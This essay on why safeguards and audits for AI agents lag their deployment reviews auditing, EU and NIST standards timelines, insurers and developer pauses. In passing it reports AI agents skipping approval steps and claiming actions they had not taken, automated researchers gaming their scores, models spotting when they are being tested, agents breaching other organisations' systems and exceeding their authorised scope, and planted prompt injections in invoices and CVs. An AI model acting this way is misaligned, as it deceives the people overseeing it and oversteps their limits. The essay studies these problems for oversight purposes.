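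Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor settings continuously. Each audit would also state the model version and settings it covers, and expire when these change materially. Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a material change. A strict definition could invalidate audits every few weeks, while a loose one could leave an audit valid for an agent that now behaves quite differently.

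Which agents to audit matters as much as any of this. If only one in ten of the 10,000 deployments can do serious damage, full audits of those 1,000 would take 6,000 person-weeks, or about a year's work for 130 auditors. An accounting firm could assemble that many people, although training them would take time. If every agent that summarizes meetings must be audited too, there may be too few auditors even for the platform method.

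### Who pays the auditor

In most of these arrangements, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that gives too many failing results may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors did not detect their frauds, as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients.

The small number of frontier developers makes this problem worse. In other fields, regulators often start to worry when one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six equally large developers would get about 17 percent of its fees from each. It would need at least seven such clients to get below 15 percent and more than ten to get below 10. Brundage and colleagues accept that a higher limit may be necessary for frontier AI. Firms that audit invoice agents could have hundreds of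 clients, so they need not depend much on any one of them, but those clients would also have many more auditors to shop among.

An evaluator that takes no payment from a developer may still soften its findings because it wants access to the developer's next model. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would let people who recently left a developer do narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit.

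Ownership of the audit firm can also create conflicts of interest. ICAEW quotes Jauffret, a senior leader at a large audit firm, who warns that selling a firm to private equity multiplies potential conflicts because these investors own many other companies. One fund might own both the vendor that built the invoice agent and the firm that audits it.

The most direct remedy is for someone else to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers, and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate results, because they pay when things go wrong. But Brundage and colleagues admit that there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and they don't recommend any of them yet. Changing who pays also wouldn't solve the problem of access. Auditors would still need contracts that guarantee access whatever they find,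 and the right to report a refusal as a bad sign.

People with a stake in the auditing business dominate the discussion of these remedies. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors, and her own firm sells the kind of assurance she discusses. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several contributors from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which could all gain from more auditing. That doesn't make their proposals wrong, and many of the proposals would restrict what auditors can do.

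Their main proposal is an independent body that accredits auditors, inspects their work and can withdraw their credentials. They model it on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The body could check an audit by having a different auditor repeat it with the same access and comparing the conclusions. In the illustration with 10,000 deployments, repeating one audit in 20 would take another 3,000 person-weeks, or about 65 people who don't work for the firms they are checking.

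## How long do standards and laws take to arrive?

Auditors need criteria for examining an agent, and standards bodies and legislatures are still writing most of them. ISO, the international standards organisation, says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. If the top AI model keeps changing every seven weeks, it will change about 22 times in those three years. Laws can take longer, especially when they depend on standards for technical detail.

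### The path to an enforced rule

The EU's AI Act depends on standards because it states many of its goals in general terms. As Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out, it requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without defining how to assess them. The European Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together on AI, to supply the detail. The standard furthest along is EN 18286, on quality management, which covers the procedures a company uses to design, test and document its AI systems.

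| Stage | What happens | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards | May 2023 |
| Draft | A committee of experts writes the text | Until autumn 2025 |
| Consultation | National standards bodies and other interested parties comment | From autumn 2025 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC approve the final text | 12 July 2026 |
| Legal recognition | The Commission checks the text against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |
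| Conformity checks and enforcement | Companies must show that they comply, and authorities can act against those that don't | From 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses |

The two 2026 dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Legal recognition matters because if a company follows a recognised standard, authorities presume that it meets the part of the law the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this presumption of conformity. A company can comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the law.

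Drafting took about 29 months, consultation and adoption about nine, and the Commission's review about three. The companies concerned then have more than a year to comply. In all, authorities can first enforce the duties this standard supports 55 months after the request. The Act itself is taking longer. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

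Even then, enforcement may be light at first. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the supplier does its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to test the system before it goes on sale.

### The EU's missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk requirements were due to take effect. A presentation published by the Council of the EU projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so companies could have faced some duties before they had the standards explaining them.

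The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to complex subject matter, limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. The original deadline was part of the problem too, because it allowed only 23 months, while ISO's usual three years would have run until May 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, 15 months after the Commission's first deadline but only two months slower than a typical standard.

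In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to save time by dropping the final formal vote whenever the consultation has a positive outcome. The committee then deals with comments from the consultation in the next version of the standard instead of the one it is about to publish. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. The law firm CMS reports objections that a smaller drafting circle and compressed steps weaken consensus. It also reports that some of the drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. The measure could not have saved much time on EN 18286, since most of the delay came before the consultation.

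The EU then postponed the legal deadlines through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028. The amending law's introductory text cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if more standards are late.

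In early December 2026, the law firm Arthur Cox still described EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. According to the firm's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, on quality management. The Commission's original request covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A company building an agent to screen job applicants therefore has a recognised standard for organising its procedures but, with a year to go, none for showing that the agent resists instructions planted in a CV.

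The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems from these duties if companies put them into service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a company deploys the recruitment agent in November 2027, it could remain exempt for years. It will matter a great deal whether a new foundation model counts as a significant design change, since agents get new models far more often than most products get redesigned.

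### Does the Act cover agents?

The AI Act covers agents, but not very well. It regulates AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, whereas much of the danger from an agent depends on its permissions. The recruitment agent is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so an invoice agent that can move $200,000 probably isn't high-risk, even though it could do more damage in an afternoon than the recruitment agent if it were hijacked.

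Some of the Act's rules already apply to agents whatever they are used for. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, which would include a supplier exchanging emails with the invoice agent. Foundation model developers have had duties, including technical documentation, since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. But none of these rules specify how a company deploying an agent should limit the agent's access or stop it.

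Galdon Clavell and colleagues tried to measure such gaps in July 2026 by comparing their own list of AI risks with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. For risks specific to agents, they found close matches in five of the 18, weaker matches in two, and none in the other 11. The AI Act was one of the two with weaker matches, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, had none.

They then compare the frameworks' publication dates with the rise of agents, which they say took roughly 18 months. Every binding framework in the comparison was finalized before or while agents became common. The frameworks written specifically for agents all date from 2025 or later. These include AIUC-1, a list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, and a profile from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The authors attribute the pattern to the years that regulators and standards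 committees need to negotiate a text.

The dates support that explanation, but two entries in the paper's table complicate it. The table shows a close match for AIR 2024, a list of risks drawn from government regulations and company policies, so at least some earlier work covered agents. Not all recent documents did, since the table shows no match for version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out in September 2025.

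The method also compares the texts' subjects rather than their legal reach. The Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to a high-risk agent even if the article never mentions agents. The authors' firm sells AI audits, so it gains if companies believe that existing rules leave a gap. Still, the authors cite two independent analyses from 2026 that also found problems in applying the Act to agents.

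A law can arrive sooner if it doesn't wait for technical standards. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. Mondaq reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after it passed. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their own safety protocols and report serious incidents. Developers can write protocols without an agreed test method, but regulators will find it hard to compare the protocols without one. Like the state audit laws, the RAISE Act places duties on developers, not on the company that sets up an invoice agent.

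### NIST's year of agents

NIST writes voluntary guidance, so it can act without new legislation. In January 2026 its testing centre asked the public to comment by 9 March on how to secure AI agents, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). On 17 February NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised guidelines and other results "in the months ahead".

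The first results for agents came fairly quickly. NIST published the incident practices and the identity tenets in October and the draft taxonomy of attacks in November, eight or nine months after the launch. The incident practices came only five months after NIST's May workshop on the subject, partly because NIST and its partner agencies adapted existing frameworks for cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk describes NIST's plan to update its main guide to incident response, a bigger job that is still to come. Companies can use the October documents now, but they can't get a certificate for following them.

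The work closest to a usable security standard for agents is much further behind. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts those controls to a particular kind of system. For instance, an overlay for agents could explain how to apply the catalogue's general control on least privilege when nobody knows in advance which files an agent will need. An auditor could then check each adapted control.

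NIST published the concept paper for its AI overlays, known as COSAiS, on 14 August 2025. The paper proposed five use cases, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST planned to take one use case at a time and to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as a model that estimates whether a borrower will repay, and asked for feedback to use in the public draft.

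In October NIST renamed the project COSIS to match the new federal wording. In early December 2026, almost 16 months after the concept paper, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only the January outline, with no draft for single or multiple agents. The 2026 fiscal year had ended on 30 September, so NIST missed its target even for the first use case.

NIST's progress on agents has been slow partly because the underlying technology is new. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts work like its agent identity project. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that most of the emailed responses to the project's concept paper came with dozens of pages of attachments. Respondents also disagreed about whether to extend or replace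 existing standards, though more wanted to extend them.

NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand from suppliers, especially in finance. A bank could ask the invoice company to follow a finished overlay for single agents. Until NIST finishes one, each bank has to write its own questions, and a supplier that sells to five banks may have to answer five different sets.

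### Card payments: ten years

Earlier technologies give some idea of how long safeguards take when money is at stake. In August 1994 an American website sold a CD to a customer who paid with an encrypted card number, often described as the first secure retail purchase on the web. Visa began requiring merchants to follow its own security programme in 2001. In December 2004, a little over ten years after the CD sale, Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies replaced their separate programmes with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its requirements include rules on storing card numbers, controlling access and testing systems.

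The common standard for card security came a decade after the first online sale, when shopping online was already routine, and companies took longer to comply with it. In January 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed that intruders had stolen card data from its systems, a theft later estimated at more than 45 million card numbers. The standard had existed for two years by then, but TJX had not met all of its requirements.

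Fraud losses and contracts sped up progress on card security. US law capped a cardholder's losses at $50, so banks and merchants bore most of the cost of stolen card numbers and had a reason to prevent theft. Under their contracts, merchants that ignored the security rules risked fines passed on by their banks and, eventually, losing the ability to take cards.

AI agents have no equivalent of the card networks. A few developers supply most of the underlying models and could set conditions for using them, but they can't see every permission a customer gives an agent, and a customer can switch to an open-weight model. Card data is also easier to define and protect. A merchant can stop storing card numbers, while an agent is often of little use without access to sensitive data or systems.

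### Encrypted web traffic: two decades

Web encryption was available almost from the start of the web's mass use. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the time, released its SSL encryption protocol in 1995. About four years later, in January 1999, the internet's main standards body published its successor, TLS. Online shops encrypted their payment pages, but most other pages were sent in plain text, so anyone on the same café network could read them. Encrypted pages did not pass half of all page loads in the Firefox browser until early 2017, about 18 years after TLS became a standard.

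Websites adopted encryption faster once it became cheap and going without it became embarrassing. In December 2015 a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began giving website owners free certificates, which software could install and renew automatically. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure", and customers started asking website owners about a problem some had ignored for years.

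The comparison with web encryption works best for agent identity. If banks and companies agreed on a format, a bank's software could check an agent's credential as automatically as a browser checks a certificate. The comparison fails for most other safeguards. Encryption does the same job on every website, and a browser can detect it in a fraction of a second. No program can check that quickly whether an invoice agent's payment limits are sensible, because that depends on the company's suppliers and how much it can afford to lose.

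### Sarbanes-Oxley: 28 months

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States expanded auditing much faster. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. The act created the board that oversees auditors and required public companies to have an auditor report on their internal controls, the checks they use to keep their accounts accurate. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the board ready to operate in April 2003, and US audit firms had to register by that October. The board's standard for auditing internal controls was approved in June 2004, and large companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

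Mandatory audits therefore began at large companies about 28 months after the law passed, even though the SEC had postponed the start date by several months. Smaller companies received repeated extensions, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's part of the requirement. The law was a response to scandal and came decades after the public began buying shares in large numbers. Companies had the audits done because they faced penalties if they didn't.

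The 28 months may be too optimistic a guide for agents, because the accounting profession already had large firms, professional examinations and a widely used framework for internal controls, published in 1992. The specialists who test AI agents number in the hundreds, and they have no comparable framework. Legislators dealing with accounting were also responding to an unmistakable failure. The attack on Hugging Face led to investigations and voluntary guidance in the US, but few people lost money, and Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI.

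In all three cases, widespread protection came after mass use, even when the technology had been ready for years. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and these are well known partly because the safeguards eventually worked. Still, they suggest that agents will need someone with the power to refuse business to those who don't comply, as a card network, a browser maker or a stock market regulator can.

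### Standards that spread in months

Technology companies have agreed on some specifications for agents much faster than standards bodies usually do. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data, so the maker of an accounting program can write one connection instead of a separate one for each model. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April. Google also released A2A that April, with more than 50 partner companies. This protocol lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. OWASP published its top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025.

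These specifications are evidence that agreement doesn't have to take three years. They also fit the US approach, in which NIST wants industry to lead. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes work to remove barriers to shared protocols, and says that the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects, including those for agent protocols.

But MCP and A2A spread quickly because each company that adopts them benefits immediately. With MCP, an agent can use more tools, and a toolmaker can reach more agents. A payment limit brings no such immediate benefit, and it occasionally blocks a payment the company wanted to make. The first version of MCP had no standard way of checking who was allowed to use a tool, so developers had to invent their own checks. A revision four months later, in March 2025, added a standard check based on OAuth but left it optional.

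OWASP's list covers safety risks, and a team designing an invoice agent would benefit from reading it, but it doesn't define what counts as addressing each risk. Two companies can both claim to have addressed the risk of an agent misusing its tools when one has a tested payment cap and the other has only added a sentence to the agent's instructions.

A formal standard that supports certification states requirements precisely enough for an assessor to decide whether a company meets them. Each version is fixed, so a contract can cite it without the meaning changing later. Its drafters have to consider comments from people outside the companies that wrote it, such as customers and consumer groups. It can also have legal effect, as EN 18286 does. These features make a standard slow to produce and slow to correct. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is a long time for a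 document about AI agents.

PCI DSS suggests that a specification can become binding without a formal standards body or a law behind it. Five card companies wrote it and made it binding through their contracts. Banks or insurers could do the same for agents by requiring companies to follow OWASP's list, but someone would first have to turn each risk into a requirement that an auditor can test. AIUC-1, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues found to be a close match for agent risks, attempts this with insurers in mind. But unlike a card network, which can stop a shop from taking cards, no insurer can yet stop a company from running an agent.

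## What could let safety work catch up?

Standards and laws take years, but safeguards for agents might catch up in other ways. AI systems could do much of the testing and repair, and a fix to one foundation model could protect thousands of companies. Companies may also be slow to give agents dangerous work. Insurers and large customers can demand safeguards without waiting for a law, and AI developers can hold back their own models.

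### Letting AI do the safety work

Safety work should speed up as models improve if AI can invent test tasks, build environments and read transcripts well enough, and if people can tell when it has done these jobs badly.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool that automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short seed instruction, for example to pose as a known supplier, send an invoice with a new bank account, and press the agent if it hesitates. An auditor model plays the supplier and makes up everything else the agent sees, including the purchase order and the bank's replies. If the agent refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user.

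In the first trial of Petri, five auditors each tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions, producing 7,770 transcripts. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person almost 1,300 hours. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other developers would trust its results.

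The main weakness is that models can often tell a simulated setting from a real one. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 picked it 2 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 10 percent.

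Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the auditor draft several versions of each step and keep the one that the tested model judged most realistic. The rates rose to 7 and 26 percent, still far from half. Asking a model directly probably overstates how often it suspects a test unprompted. But the more realistic audits did find different faults. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 more often skipped approval steps and reported actions it hadn't taken. A company needs to know this if its invoice agent is supposed to wait for a clerk's approval. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead tries to make audits realistic by starting each one from a real coding session.

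Petri's scores also depend heavily on how the tester sets it up. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) scored coding agents from 1 to 10 on how much they used unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. When the auditor was given a real codebase for inspiration, one average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When it was given transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark, another rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the transcripts' effect.

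Petri is therefore useful for finding faults and comparing models under the same settings, but it can't show that an agent makes fewer than one bad payment in 10,000. The security practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) also wanted to know whether their auditing agents used current attacks and how reliably those agents detected failures. Checking this also takes human work, though one check can serve many audits.

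AI agents can also repair some of the faults that audits find. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presented such work in August as a way to let safety research keep pace. The paper now has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten kinds of failure, including deception and prompt injection. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and compared results with one another.

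For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33 percent, so an agent can't win by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

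Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But being able to make many attempts cheaply is an advantage, and an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

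The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts were included in the reported results, though Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 to score 65 percent on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72 percent. Sonnet had used Petri to guide the training, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

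These agents had a numerical score to improve, but much research starts without one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in data. Each paper's questions went to one agent, which had six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented servers and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

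The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers who assessed the work knew that AI had written it and had themselves already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, so the problems are less likely to be specific to one model.

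Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, so the task probably explains most of the difference. Many of the repairs companies need do have a measurable target, such as the share of forged invoices that hijack an agent. But someone has to build the measure first, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people are still pivotal in devising benchmarks, especially at the ideas stage. If nobody has thought to test whether the invoice agent pays suppliers that have closed, no automated researcher will fix that fault. Automation speeds up the repair of known faults, so the shortage becomes one of people who can spot and define new ones.

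A larger worry is mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about AI far more capable than today's, but one of its points applies to ordinary audits. Agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If three auditing agents each miss a tenth of forgeries independently, only one forgery in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same forgeries, one in ten gets through, and the second and third agents add nothing. Using agents from different developers and having a person check a sample would help.

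Even good automation might not close the lag, because AI also speeds up capability work. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only over days of agentic work, which makes each experiment slow. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### One fix for many agents

Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on three families of models, so a few developers can improve protection for many users. Anthropic's customers, for example, don't have to design the safeguards that the company added around its browser agent.

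Ordinary software offers a precedent. For years, attackers hid malicious macros (small programs) in Office documents. After Microsoft announced that Office would by default block macros in files from the internet, attackers' use of such attachments fell by about two thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, according to the security vendor Proofpoint. The attacks continued, though, because many attackers switched to other file types.

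A fix to the model won't help if the fault lies in how a company set up its agent. If the invoice agent uses the clerk's password and can pay anyone any amount, even the best model update won't change that access. Shared software also spreads mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. A bad update to a widely used filter could likewise make thousands of invoice agents reject genuine bills or accept forged ones at once.

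Platforms can help by setting safer defaults. A template for agents that pay invoices could block every new payee until a person approves it, so a company would have to remove the protection deliberately. Platforms can also release updates in stages. If a platform with 10,000 corporate customers sends a bad update to 1 percent of them first, it reaches 100 companies before anyone has a chance to stop it. But no platform knows which suppliers a company trusts or how much it can afford to lose, and a developer can't update an open-weight model that customers run on their own computers. Shared fixes are therefore most promising against prompt injection and careless default settings.

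### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread only as fast as organisations can change. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where errors are dangerous, since regulation and the consequences of failure hold companies back. If they are right, there may be years to build safeguards for payments or hospitals. Both also co-wrote the Kirgis study, which fits their view that progress will be gradual.

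Adoption is still patchy. In November 2026, Zvi's newsletter *AI #193* collected remarks from people who work with large companies. The economist Samuel Hammond said only about half of the Fortune 500 had adopted AI, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he occasionally met Fortune 100 companies with no coding agents at all. A large European logistics company blamed German works councils for its lack of AI. These are anecdotes, but they agree with the surveys, in which most companies don't run agents at scale and few seem to let them make payments.

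High stakes don't always slow adoption, though. To explain why caution is sensible, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a hospital software company. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases, but hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when they published that finding in 2021. The hospitals trusted Epic's figures, as a company today might trust an agent's system card.

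Agents can also end up doing dangerous work without anyone deciding that they should. Programmers adopted coding agents quickly, partly because a mistake in a draft does little harm. But the same agents now change live systems, including some that run banks and hospitals. A coding agent that maintains a hospital's appointment system affects patients even if the hospital has banned AI from its wards.

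Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that coding is an exception, since programmers can test an agent's work quickly and undo much of it. That seems right, and it supports their argument about invoices, because a company can't easily recover money once it has left the country. But slow adoption helps only if companies use the time to build safeguards. Waiting two years to let an agent pay suppliers doesn't make the payments safer if the company then gives the agent the clerk's password.

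### Insurers, customers and courts

An insurer can change its terms at the next annual renewal, much faster than a legislature can pass a law. Cyber insurance is a good precedent. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, in which a password alone isn't enough to log in. This gave companies that had put it off for years a reason to install it.

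Many insurers have first responded to AI by moving to exclude it from coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

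In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for losses caused by underperforming AI, through a policy developed by Armilla, a start-up that assesses AI models. The policy could pay out if, say, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent and caused a loss. Such a policy needs a test at the start, because otherwise nobody could show that performance had dropped. The AI Underwriting Company links insurance to audits more directly, through its AIUC-1 standard.

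A company without AI cover has to bear its own losses, which is a reason to be careful, but no insurer checks its payment limits. When cover comes with conditions, the insurer checks whether the company meets them. The hopeful outcome is that insurers exclude AI from general policies and sell separate AI cover to companies that pass an audit. These policies are too new to show whether insured agents fail less often.

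Insurers have little loss data to price this risk, but correlated losses may be the harder problem. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from one provider's mistake. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 invoice agents, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays for about ten losses in a typical year and rarely more than 20. If a shared flaw makes all the agents fail together, it pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. The more agents rely on the same models, the harder they are to insure. Insurers can cap what they pay for any single event, but then the insured companies bear the rest.

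Large customers and online platforms may have more power than insurers, because they can refuse to deal with an agent. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model who should decide whether a user's agent may operate inside an online account. If the platform can refuse any agent, users and developers have less reason to invest in good ones. If it has to accept every agent, developers spend too little on safety because others bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu favour guaranteed access for agents that pass a certification, with the platform free to refuse the rest. Their simulations use made-up values, so they are weak evidence of how well this would work. If a meaningful certificate existed, a bank that admitted only certified payment agents would give the invoice company a much stronger reason to get tested than any guidance has.

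Courts put some pressure on companies to make agents safer, but mostly after harm has occurred. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot, but the award was only about C$800. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software, including AI. These rules let people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but if an AI agent failed to pay a supplier's invoice, the supplier would have to rely on its contract.

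ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI since the summer's incidents, and that the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the case could take years. The threat of a large award may change developers' behavior before it ends, but it does less to stop other companies from giving their agents too much access.

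### Holding back the models

The lag can also shrink when deployment slows. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work between July and September 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's. The Associated Press and Reuters reported OpenAI's September decisions.

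| What the company held back | For how long | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments, plus outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks for the training environments, as disclosed on 31 August | Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September |
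| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in additional safeguards | New GPT-6.2 models came out in November |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case. OpenAI gave up a planned release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An invoice agent with the same fault might add a supplier without permission because that was the quickest way to finish a job.

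In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the other two steps need rivals and governments to agree. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI.

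Competition has continued since then. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta released Muse Wonder, according to Zvi's *AI #190*. Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, about two weeks after Argon (Zvi, *AI #192*). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (Zvi, *AI #195*). Anthropic was also selling shares to the public for the first time that month, and a long pause could now drive away investors as well as customers. In its filing, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, which could make its next pause easier to verify but don't oblige it to pause.

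Pausing new training also doesn't slow the use of models already on sale. While OpenAI's training was paused in August, any company could have given an agent running on an older model more access to the company's bank account. Two weeks is about as long as METR needs for one evaluation of a model, and much less than most companies would need to list their agents and set limits for each.

A longer gap between releases would still help the companies that use agents. Suppose the invoice company adopts every new model on the day it comes out and then takes three weeks to retest its agent. The agent would run without a completed test 43 percent of the time if models change every seven weeks, but only 21 percent if they change every 14 weeks. The company could cut this to zero by keeping the old model until the new one passes, if the developer leaves the old one available that long.

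## What would a realistic timeline need?

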